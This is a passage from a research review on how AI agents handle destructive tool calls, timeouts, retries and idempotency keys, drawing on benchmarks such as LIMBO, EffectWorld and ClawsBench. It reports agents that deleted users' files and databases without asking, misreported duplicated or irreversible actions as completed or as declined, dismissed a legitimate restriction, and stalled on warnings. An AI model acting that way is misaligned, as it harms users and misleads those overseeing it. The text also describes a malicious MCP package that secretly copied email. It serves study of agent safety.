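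The word "consciously" is the hardest part to apply to a model, since nobody can observe what a model is conscious of. It is more practical to ask what information was in its context. An agent is then reckless if that information showed a risk serious enough to need a check and the agent acted without one. This standard is stricter than the Code's, under which a person who honestly fails to take in a warning is at most negligent. Many of the failures that Liu and colleagues traced to warnings the agent had already received would probably count as reckless. The PocketOS deletion does too. The agent apparently hadn't read that the deletion was permanent, which alone would suggest negligence, but other warning signs were in its context.

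### Assuming the worst or going ahead

When a tool's description doesn't state its side effects, an agent can assume the worst. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible, and MCP's defaults similarly treat an unlabeled tool as possibly destructive. The main argument for this caution, given in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), is that an agent can recover from wrongly refusing a valid action but may never recover from a destructive one. That is usually true, but not when refusing also does lasting harm, as with the full disk.

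The argument against always checking is that an agent that checks everything is of little use, so it has to go ahead most of the time. An agent that made a thousand calls like the one in the example would spend 50 hours on checks. If each accident wasted an hour, those checks would save only 20 hours. Most tools are also fairly harmless. Waghmare and Sufi rated 62% of their 536 tools as read-only and 21% as irreversible, though these are draft ratings by a small company. Reversibility can be hard to judge even for people who set out to do so. The human reviewer, one of the two authors, approved 148 ratings in the AI-assisted review, and only about half matched the draft. Most of the others were more severe, partly because the review used different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

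Caution also burdens users with requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack and found that their software would have stopped to ask for approval 1,904 times, or on more than one call in five. They had already rated the tools in these runs, and an agent that assumed the worst about unrated tools would ask at least as often. The recordings all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and can't show how users would have reacted to the requests.

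Some models are more cautious than others. In Liu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back in 79.0% of the tasks that required it, but completed only 76.5% of the tasks it should have carried out. Gemini 3.1 Pro held back in 65.4% and completed 90.5%. Their overall scores were almost identical. Which is better depends on the tools. Gemini is better for looking up restaurants, but for deleting volumes, its extra mistakes would soon outweigh the time it saved.

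Neither reply works for every call, but an agent can let read-only calls through and examine only those that change something. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes such a system, called BlackSwan. Before a state-changing call runs, the system works out which observable facts would show the call to be wrong, then tests for them. For a deletion, one such fact would be that a production server is still using the volume.

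The agent can also save effort by separating facts about the tool from facts about the object. An agent with twenty volumes to delete needs to check only once whether the provider deletes volumes permanently, because the answer is the same for every volume until the provider changes its policy. It has to check each volume for production data before deleting it, because that can differ from one volume to the next.

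## Timeouts, retries and duplicated actions

An agent sometimes needs to check after a call as well as before it, because a call can fail without showing whether it took effect. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay a $400 invoice and gets no answer within a minute, so the client reports a timeout. The service may never have received the request, it may have paid the invoice but its reply was lost, or it may still be processing the payment. If the agent pays again, the supplier could get $800, and if it stops, the supplier could get nothing. Even a complete tool description wouldn't help, because the agent needs to know what happened to this particular call.

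Always repeating a call when its reply is lost is a bad rule. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, tested a program that retried after every lost reply. The program duplicated the action in all 400 trials on five workflows that had no protection against repeats. It caused no duplicates on a workflow that changed a database's structure, because the database rejected the second attempt.

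### Why checking isn't always enough

A more careful agent looks up the payments first and pays again only if it finds none. That works if the request never arrived, and it works if only the reply got lost. It fails if the request is still on its way, as in this invented example:

| Time | The first request got lost | The first request is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent sends the payment, and it never arrives | The agent sends the payment, and it waits in a queue |
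| 10:01 | The agent gets a timeout | The agent gets a timeout |
| 10:02 | The list of payments shows nothing | The list of payments shows nothing |
| 10:03 | The agent pays again, and the service charges $400 | The agent pays again, and the service charges $400 |
| 10:05 | Nothing happens | The service processes the first request and charges another $400 |
| Total | $400 | $800 |

Until 10:05 the agent sees the same things in both timelines, so it has no basis for acting differently. If it had stopped at 10:02, the invoice would have remained unpaid in the left-hand timeline. Waiting longer would have helped here only because the delay was short, and an agent that waits an hour will still pay twice if the first request takes two hours.

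Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, turns this into a proof. Take any method that relies only on what the agent can observe and is certain to get the invoice paid within a time $T$ if the first request got lost. In that case only a second request can pay the invoice, so the method must send one by $T$. Now suppose that the first request isn't lost but takes effect after a delay $\delta$, and that the list of payments runs behind by $\lambda$. If

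$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then the agent has seen nothing different by the time it acts. It sends the second request here too, and the service pays twice.

The proof doesn't cover an agent that is willing to leave the invoice unpaid, or one that can ask somebody with better information. It also assumes the delay has no known limit. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than $\Delta$ after the agent sends it, the agent can wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ and then trust what it sees. Li notes that few services document such a limit. Without one, an agent that must finish the task and has nobody to ask can't be sure that a retry won't pay the invoice twice.

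### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is to make repeated requests harmless. An idempotency key is a label that the client sends with a request, and the service carries out only the first request it receives with a given key. Suppose the agent in the example labels both payments "invoice-1187". The second request pays the invoice at 10:03. When the delayed first request arrives at 10:05, the service recognizes the key and returns the earlier result without charging again. If the first request was lost, the service has no record of the key, so it processes the second normally.

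Li proves that this works if the agent keeps resending the request with the same key until it gets an answer. The service acts at most once because every copy carries the same key, and at least once because the agent keeps trying until it gets an answer. The agent never has to find out whether an earlier request succeeded. Wang makes the more general point that an interface can remove ambiguity either by showing the agent which situation it is in or by making the same next step safe in both.

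The guarantee has limits. In Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with a different amount causes an error. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) assumes a service that keeps keys for 24 hours, after which reusing the key no longer makes a repeat safe.

Preventing a duplicate also doesn't establish what happened to the original action. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, repeatedly crashed the software that carries out an agent's calls, just after an action had taken effect. One version had keys and a log but no step for checking the target service for the action's outcome. It produced no duplicates in 100 such trials but couldn't establish the outcome of any of them. With every safeguard switched on, the software recovered in all 300 recovery trials, but ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. Xu's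 preprint covers a single system, so other software may slow down less.

Trofimov and Novikov point out that the Model Context Protocol's "idempotent" label doesn't supply an idempotency key. A developer whose tool accepts one therefore has to list it as an ordinary parameter. The protocol's tasks feature lets a server return a handle that the client can use to check on a slow job. But the handle can also get lost before it reaches the client, and then the client doesn't know whether the job exists.

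A key can also become optional when developers turn a web interface into a set of tools. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents. The protocol's ordinary web interface requires a key on requests that change a checkout, but its MCP version doesn't, so an agent can complete a purchase with a valid call that has no key. In the researchers' formal model, repeating that call can charge the customer twice and place a duplicate order. They didn't show that this has happened to a real customer.

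### The LIMBO experiment

Li, a researcher at Microsoft, tested how agents cope with such failures in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for social media, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. The tasks are ordinary office work, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. Each task ends with a request to do everything exactly once. The service malfunctions in one of 12 ways at a chosen write (a call that changes something). The agent can look up earlier actions on most of the services, wait, or ask a human operator, who knows what happened to any write that returned an error. A program then counts duplicates from the services' records, including double charges that the agent later refunds.

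The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models from five companies. Most runs used a minimal agent program, and others used GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI or a program called Hermes. The four faults below separate the cases most clearly:

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
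| It took effect, but the service reported an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

(Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it had completed only 87% of its runs.)

When the action succeeded but the reply was lost, the frontier models almost always checked, found that the action had gone through and moved on. The weaker models often repeated the action, especially after an error message that made it look as if the call had failed without taking effect. They could usually have checked what had happened.

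*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a different set of tasks, where a write returned the same error whether or not it had worked. The weaker models tested failed 34% of the tasks they had passed without the fault. One model checked before retrying in one run but not in another with the same fault, so an agent that is able to check may still not do it reliably.

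Checking whether a write had succeeded misled agents when the write was delayed. In one LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout while publishing a LinkedIn post, listed the recent posts, didn't find it and published it again. The original post also went live, 90 seconds after Claude had sent it. Claude reported the task as completed.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed write also produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings run behind, and they waited out the documented lag but counted it from the timeout, before the write had taken effect. If a post goes live 90 seconds after the agent sends it and the listing runs three minutes behind, the post appears in the listing after four and a half minutes. An agent that gets a timeout after 30 seconds and then waits three minutes checks the listing a minute too early.

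Frontier agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether a write had gone through. For writes they couldn't look up, they asked the operator in 87% of the runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate was 13%. For unprotected writes they could look up, the rate was 28% to 31%. An unreliable lookup therefore led to more duplicates than having no lookup, at least when an operator who knew the answer was available.

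The model still mattered somewhat for delayed writes. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them, while Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. In one run, Astra asked the operator about a LinkedIn post instead of publishing it again. But when the network delivered a write twice, every frontier model had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75%. The agent sees an ordinary success in that case, so only a key sent with the first request can help. Li estimates that the tool's design accounted for 81% of the explained variation in duplicates from delayed and twice-delivered writes, and the model for 8%. For faults that an immediate lookup could settle, the model accounted for 53% and the tool's design for 30%. The choice of agent program made almost no difference.

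Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain. These reports weren't necessarily dishonest, since many of the duplicates came from writes delivered twice, where the agent saw only success. After a timeout, though, an agent has reason to suspect that its check came too early. LIMBO's final report had a field for uncertain actions, and a user who saw the payment listed there would have known to look at the bank statement.

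### Keys compared with waiting

In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the 11 kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept a key. Li then made a version in which all 11 do, and the tool descriptions explain the new parameter. Across four models, the duplicate rate in runs with a fault fell from 28% to 4%. For delayed writes it fell from 61% to 9%, and for writes delivered twice from 74% to 7%. The instructions didn't mention keys, but agents used them in 98% of the runs.

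A warning without a key helped much less. When Li added a sentence to each description saying the write was not idempotent, duplicates stayed about the same (24%, against 22% without it). That is plausible, because most agents already checked before repeating a call, and the warning gave them no better way to check. Accurate information about lookups was more useful. When Li removed the statements about how far each listing lags, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%.

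Li also tested software that made the agent's second attempt wait and then checked again before letting it through. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait worked in 99% of runs, which is better than the 91% that agents achieved with keys. The result was quite different when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Method | Runs with every action done exactly once | Average simulated time per run |
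|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Li chose this range of delays, so the percentages would differ for a real service. But if the delays have no known limit, any wait will be too short for some of them.

Client software can also cause duplicates, because some programs retry a failed request several times before returning anything to the model. When Li switched on such retries, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agent had made one call, and neither the tool description nor the result indicated that the service had received two.

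One of Li's safeguards made GPT-6 Sol less careful. The software checked before any repeated write and informed the model that it did. The model then asked the operator about delayed writes 3% of the time instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the check couldn't detect delayed requests either.

LIMBO can't show how common these failures are, because its services are simulated and Li inserted the faults. Its instructions also include a sentence asking for everything to be done exactly once, which real instructions are less likely to have. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could settle and from 58% to 71% for delayed writes, so the main results probably understate duplication under ordinary instructions.

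### How agents misuse keys

A key protects an action only if the first request has one and every repeat uses the same one. Li examined delayed writes that agents repeated in a setting where every write accepted a key. None of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action. *FinalityBench* (2026) found similar results with simple hand-written payment programs. Those that reused the original reference never charged twice, while those that created a new one charged twice whenever the original payment eventually went through.

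A few words in the context can make a model choose the wrong key. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues told models that a call had timed out, that a lookup had found nothing, and that resending with the original key was safe. They also showed the models a second key that was wrong for the request. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered correctly in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called this second key an "Alternative key string", but when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna recovered correctly in only 10 of 40, used the wrong key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time.

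"Candidate recovery key" sounds like a suggestion, so Luna's choice was understandable. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning and tested them on only four similar software tasks. But the prompt stated the retry rules correctly in every case, and one misleading label still made a smaller model disregard them.

### Errors in the agent's own code

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines failures that occurred naturally, unlike the deliberately injected faults in the experiments above. The failures come from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. An agent might write a block of code that adds an item to a shopping cart, saves an address and places an order. If the third step fails, the first two have already taken effect. In 13,988 recorded runs, the researchers found 1,897 blocks that had failed after at least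 one write. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent's revised code issued the same writes again.

Many of those repeats were harmless or necessary. To find the harmful ones, the researchers replayed a sample of 200 cases and compared the apps' databases before and after. This confirmed that 145 of the failed blocks had taken partial effect. Of the 143 with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Weighted to represent all the cases, the rate of harmful recovery was 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent duplicated something. In the others, it deleted the user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product.

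The interface let the agent see the completed writes in these cases, so most of the duplicates look like failures to check. The sample is weak evidence about today's best models, because more than half of the confirmed cases came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and most of the rest came from models released before 2025.

Keys helped less here than in LIMBO. In a pilot with 17 of the cases, gpt-oss-20b had to give each operation an identifying key, and the software would carry out only one operation per key. The model caused about as much harm as before, because it gave rewritten calls new keys even when they repeated completed work. A stronger model might do better, but the researchers conclude that software shouldn't rely on the model alone to supply keys.

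Alternatively, the software can create the key from the call itself, so that identical calls get identical keys. The researchers' analysis of the recorded runs found that this could have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 of the confirmed cases, however, it would also have caught writes that the task required. For example, an agent that empties a cart and then has to add the same product again makes two identical calls, and both are intended. The text of a call doesn't show whether the agent is retrying an action or intends a second one.

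### AFT-Bench

Wang built AFT-Bench to measure the effect of the tool interface. Each comparison uses matched pairs of runs with the same task, model, starting data and fault but different tool interfaces. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the comparisons for duplicates and for unsafe changes had 72 pairs each.

In the duplicate test, the service carries out the action, then the test software drops the reply. With the plain interface, the agent gets a timeout and no assurance about what a retry would do. The richer interface tracks each action and makes retries safe. It reduced duplicated actions by 56.9 percentage points (95% interval 37.5 to 76.4).

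In another test, the data changed or the agent lost permission between planning and acting. With the richer interface, the service could refuse a write if the record had changed since the agent read it. Unsafe commits, changes made using outdated data or without permission, fell by 50.0 points (30.6 to 68.1).

These gains come partly from safeguards that the software running the tools enforced for the richer interface but not for the plain one. An agent could resend a payment without understanding keys, and the service would still pay only once. The comparison therefore can't show how much agents would have improved from better information alone.

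Wang also acknowledges choosing faults that would trigger these safeguards. The 56.9-point reduction applies to runs in which a reply is lost after the action has taken effect, so it doesn't show how many duplicates a company would avoid in a normal month. The reduction also depends on how often agents duplicate actions without the safeguards. Agents with the plain interface did so in at least 56.9% of Wang's runs, but frontier models in LIMBO did so in only 0.5% of runs with much the same fault. Much of the difference is probably because LIMBO's agents could usually look up what had happened and were told to do everything exactly once.

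The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models. Wang repeated the safety tests with a real database. The plain interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, while the richer interfaces led to none.

Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of information by varying whether the agent could check the final state of the data after a misleading report from the tool. When the agent could check, incorrect final claims fell by 27.8 points overall. They fell by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but did not fall for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid those errors.

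### When every call succeeds

In their work on interrupted workflows, Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways an agent's actions can leave the world in the wrong state, with constructed examples. The most familiar is paying an invoice twice. An agent can also assume after a timeout that the payment went through and close the order, which leaves the supplier unpaid if it didn't. Or it can ask for a refund as a precaution, which is a mistake if the first payment never happened.

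Other failures can happen without a timeout. In one example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both calls succeed, but the total is €100 over budget. The agent calls off the trip and cancels the hotel, then finds that the flight is non-refundable. The user has spent €900 on a trip that won't take place. If the flight tool's description had said that the ticket was non-refundable, the agent would have had a good reason to get both prices before booking either.

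Even a successful cancellation may come too late. Suppose one part of a workflow provisionally reserves a meeting room and another part sends invitations that name it. If the agent then releases the room, the guests still have the wrong address. Or suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. The withdrawal tool works as described, but the supplier has already acted on the offer, and the agent has no tool to undo that.

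## Whether models act more carefully when told the consequences

Suppose a developer changes a tool's description from "Delete a volume" to "Deletes the volume and all its backups at once; nobody can restore them," without changing how the tool works. To measure the effect, a researcher could give one model the same task many times, using each description half the time, and count how often it deletes the volume without checking or asking the user. Any difference beyond chance would be due solely to disclosing the consequences.

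Clean tests of this kind on leading models and destructive tools are hard to find. The closest experiments use very small models, warn the model about duplicates instead of destruction, or give it a rule instead of a fact about the tool.

### EffectWorld

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych of the Czech Technical University in Prague describe EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. They also built a simulated online shop with 17 different tools. Every tool has a declared type:

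| Type | What a call does | Office example | Shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Estimate delivery |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Find events | Look up an order |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Add an item to the cart |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, with no way back | Send an email | Place an order |

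Whether an action counts as "write" or "destructive" depends on its consequences, so sending an email is destructive here, although it might not be under the Model Context Protocol's narrower definition.

The model normally doesn't see these types. Its standing instructions require it to confirm before any irreversible action, but it has to work out which actions are irreversible from each tool's name, description and parameters. A scripted user approves every proposal it recognizes. Afterwards, a program replays the model's calls on a fresh copy of the office and compares them with the declared types. A run passes this check if the user approved every destructive call, the model repeated no write that was unsafe to repeat, and the model read each item before changing it. The check needs no human or second model to judge the run.

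The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters. Before any extra training, it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending emails or moving events. In a harder set of tasks, it was also too hesitant, completing only 32% of those in which the user wanted an event canceled and had said there was no need to ask.

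The model therefore tended to ask, but about the wrong calls. Perhaps it associated "irreversible" with deletions but not emails. If so, a label on the email tool might have helped, but Kovalenko and Redchych didn't give the untrained model the labels.

### What training changed, and what the labels added

The researchers then trained the model on nearly 3,000 office tasks with correct solutions, together with public examples of tool use. On new tasks with the same office tools, the model almost stopped making destructive calls without confirmation, and it solved 99% of the tasks, up from 53%.

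The shop tested whether the model had learned to ask before irreversible actions in general. None of its tools appeared in training, but the instructions contained the same confirmation rule. The trained model made 24 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the untrained one. The trained versions did especially badly on purchases, paying without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. In one run, the agent made a confirmed purchase, then placed the order twice more when the user disliked the wording of its answer.

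Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the confirmation habit had attached itself to the names of the office tools. To loosen this link, they trained another version with each tool's type and idempotence written into its description. They also gave the office tools different names in a third of the simulated training examples. The number of unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19:

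| Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | Types not in the descriptions | Types in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7 | Not tested |
| Trained model | 24 | 19, with some tools also renamed during training |

The model now asked before half of the purchases, up from 32%. But the overall improvement could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the change in violations per task runs from a decrease of 0.062 to an increase of 0.002, and it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

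Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to disclosure, because the renamed tools could have caused it. The comparison that would have isolated the effect of disclosure is the empty cell in the table. The untrained model made only 7 mistakes in the shop, which left little room for improvement. It made 94 in the office, so the office would have been the better place to test disclosure.

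The researchers also trained three smaller models without the labels. After training, their unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 39 and from 2 to 6. The low starting figures are weak evidence of caution, because before training the models solved only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks and had few chances to complete a purchase.

These results may not extend to frontier models. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small set of added weights on tasks built around only 18 tools, a narrow basis for learning what "irreversible" means. A large model that has practiced with thousands of tools probably relies less on particular names. Size also seemed to help with unfamiliar tools in general, since the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 83% of the shop tasks and the smaller ones solved 35% to 54%. Frontier agents also act on what they read in descriptions. In Li's LIMBO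 experiment, for example, they used the documented idempotency keys.

### Warnings, prices and visible facts

Li came close to testing a warning on its own by adding a sentence about idempotence, which barely changed the duplicate rate in LIMBO. But most of those agents were already careful, and an agent that is about to delete a volume without asking has more room to improve.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses a similar design to study cost. It keeps a web search tool the same and varies how the description presents the cost of using it. One version also includes the number of calls the model has left. This is the right way to study whether a stated price affects spending, but a search destroys nothing, so the experiment can't show whether a model would take more care over a deletion.

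Wording alone can change what models do. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that a combination of edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than 11 times as often as a competing tool with the original text. But choosing between two tools is a different decision from holding back, and a persuasive description gives the model a reason to act.

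*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) comes closer to testing restraint, although it varies what the tool's results show, not what its description says. In one part of the study, 27 of 31 agents readily acted when nothing stood in the way. When the results showed that another record depended on the one in question, 15 of those 27 acted in at most a quarter of runs, and the other 12 acted more often. Misreading the results is unlikely to be the main reason agents still acted. In a separate check without the action tool, 29 of the 31 agents correctly reported the number of dependent records at least 80% of the time.

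### Rules instead of facts

The evidence that models respond to explicit rules is better. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that are falsely accused of a mistake after doing a job correctly. Some respond by undoing good work. The researchers tried a written rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before it deletes or reverses anything it has already verified. They also tried enforcement with software that blocked such calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time.

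| Safeguard | Over-correction, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 combined |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9 |
| Written rule | 13.2 |
| Enforced block | 11.9 |

The written rule worked nearly as well as enforcement, even though the agents still had every tool and were free to break the rule. The figures combine two models, so one may have followed the rule much better than the other.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave agents the option to quit a task. One version only offered the option, and another also explained when to use it. The researchers describe a strong "compulsion to act", which the explicit instructions could overcome, making the agents substantially safer.

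The rule "Ask before any irreversible deletion" is useless if the agent doesn't know which deletions are irreversible. The EffectWorld agents had the rule but not that information. The description "This deletion is permanent" provides the information but leaves the agent to decide what to do about it. A developer can put both in one description, for example "Permanent. Confirm the volume's name with the user first."

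Models can also respond too strongly. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that false warnings in untrusted text can make agents withhold legitimate actions, and that the effect depends on the wording, the model and the environment.

### ClawsBench

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested six models on imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. In 24 of the 44 tasks, an agent could do serious harm, for example by deleting protected emails or sharing confidential files. A program compared the databases before and after each run, and counted the run as unsafe if harmful actions brought its score below zero. An agent that did nothing scored zero, so it counted as safe.

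The researchers varied two kinds of help. Skill files, like tool descriptions, explained how to use each service, including its commands and required parameters. A separate set of ten rules covered how the agent should behave. One rule required it to check whether an email or user was protected before deleting or removing anything.

With both kinds of help, agents acted unsafely in 7% to 33% of the safety runs, depending on the model and the program that ran it. In OpenClaw, the one agent program that the researchers used with all six models, the results were:

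| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe safety runs | Safety runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

The order of the models means little. The 95% interval for Opus runs from 8% to 40%, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

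Without skill files or rules, agents in OpenClaw were unsafe in at most 4% of safety runs, but only because they could do very little. They completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. Skill files made them capable but also raised the unsafe rate, and the rules reversed some of that increase. Flash-Lite, running in Google's Gemini CLI, was unsafe in 48% of runs with the skill files alone and in 33% with the rules added. But in OpenClaw, the same model's unsafe rate went from 18% to 23% when the rules were added, a change well within the margin of error.

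In several ClawsBench failures, the relevant fact was in front of the agent or one lookup away, so the benchmark is not a test of missing tool descriptions. GLM-5 removed a protected user from a Slack channel without checking whether the user was on leave. On one task in Gemini CLI, Flash-Lite shared confidential contracts in all ten of its runs with skill files. It did so with a single call each time, although opening the files would have shown what they were.

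In another task, a legal document included the line "Do not amend contracts until client notification is complete." GLM-5 in OpenClaw violated this restriction in 67% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never violated it in OpenClaw, but in Claude Code it noticed the restriction, dismissed it and changed all five contracts. It had misapplied one of the ten rules, which was to treat the contents of documents as data and ignore any commands embedded in them. Sonnet mistook the legal restriction for such a command.

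The imitation services displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". GPT-5.4 stopped because of this warning in 39 runs in the agent program OpenClaw, but continued as normal in Codex, another agent program. These refusals partly explain GPT-5.4's low unsafe rate.

The researchers designed the safety tasks to provoke violations, so the range of 7% to 33% isn't an estimate of how often agents do harm in ordinary office work.

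### Destructive actions in OpenAI's coding models

Coding agents are a useful comparison because they can identify what a deletion command does even if the description of the command-line tool doesn't mention it. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI, 2025), both include a section on avoiding data-destructive actions. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards.

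GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 on OpenAI's test of "destructive action avoidance", where higher is better. The next three models scored 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex specifically to avoid destructive actions and cope with conflicting edits, which probably explains much of the last increase. This suggests that a developer can make a model more careful without telling it anything new about its tools. However, OpenAI designed the test as well as training the model, and the scores don't measure what a warning would have added.

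Serious deletions continued after that. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about Codex, collects reports from users of the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. If that was the agent's own phrase, it had identified the tests as destructive. According to the post, every reported deletion happened when the agent had full access to the computer and no sandbox.

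The system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by nocode.tech, attributes the model's misbehavior partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". It also describes the model's tendency to assume that an action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. A better tool description would do little about that assumption, because the assumption is about what the user wants, not what the tool does.

### Interfaces or models

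Operational ambiguity, which no model can overcome by reasoning alone, gives some support to the view that recklessness is mainly a fault of interfaces. In Wang's recovery tests, when a connection broke during a job, agents recovered in all 72 matched pairs with an interface that let them resume the job, and in none without it. The difference was just as large when the program lost its working memory and only some interfaces kept a lasting record of the job. All three models showed the same pattern, so switching among them would not have helped.

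This evidence is strong for recovery after a fault but weaker for careless deletion, because the better interfaces let agents take new actions, while a warning that deletion is permanent only gives them information. An agent about to delete a volume can also usually ask the user, so ambiguity rarely excuses the deletion.

Those who blame the models can point to the tests by Liu and colleagues, in which many agents went ahead despite a warning. Some of those agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have declined the task. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* gives an example with Qwen3.5-27B, from a version of its test in which a cancellation was irreversible and a second record also matched the request. In 63% of the runs in which the model acted on a page of results, it mentioned the other match only in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

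*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) identifies two ways a model can know about a risk and still act dangerously. It may know about a type of risk in general but not recognize it in a particular case, or it may recognize the risk when asked to assess a run but still take the dangerous action when it is the agent. With safety guidelines in the prompt, Claude 3.5 passed 55.2% of the tests instead of 18.3%, and GPT-4 passed 49.1% instead of 18.6%. Both models are old. The guidelines helped them a great deal, but they still failed about half the tests, so the result can be cited for or against relying on guidelines.

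For destructive calls, the stronger argument is that the models are at fault. They usually had a safe alternative, and OpenAI's scores suggest that training can make them more careful even with familiar commands. The PocketOS agent had also received rules against guessing and acting without permission. But many agents stopped when the facts were visible, and in the experiment on false accusations, a written rule worked almost as well as an enforced block. Models are probably more likely to heed a warning when it appears where they make the call and specifies what to do next than when they have to find it in a legal document and weigh it against their other instructions.

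## Descriptions that mislead on purpose

Asking for better tool descriptions helps only if the developer wants to disclose what the tool does. A developer who forgot to mention that a deletion also removes the backups gains nothing from the omission and will probably correct it when a user complains, but one who secretly collects users' data benefits for as long as nobody notices. If asked for a fuller description, that second developer would write a longer false one, and would enter "none" in a required field for side effects.

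It is often hard to tell whether a developer wrote a misleading description on purpose. The weather tool mentioned earlier would have the same code whether its developer wanted better recommendations or data to sell. Published rates of description–code inconsistency therefore include both honest mistakes and deception, so they don't show how common deception is.

### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package was an MCP server that let AI agents send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project, and the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that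 sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

Postmark confirms the secret copying and the version number. The company says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, gives the same version and lists Google's open-source security team as its source. Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer did not reply, but then deleted the package. The motive is unknown, but an honest mistake seems unlikely, because Koi traced the outside address to another of the developer's projects.

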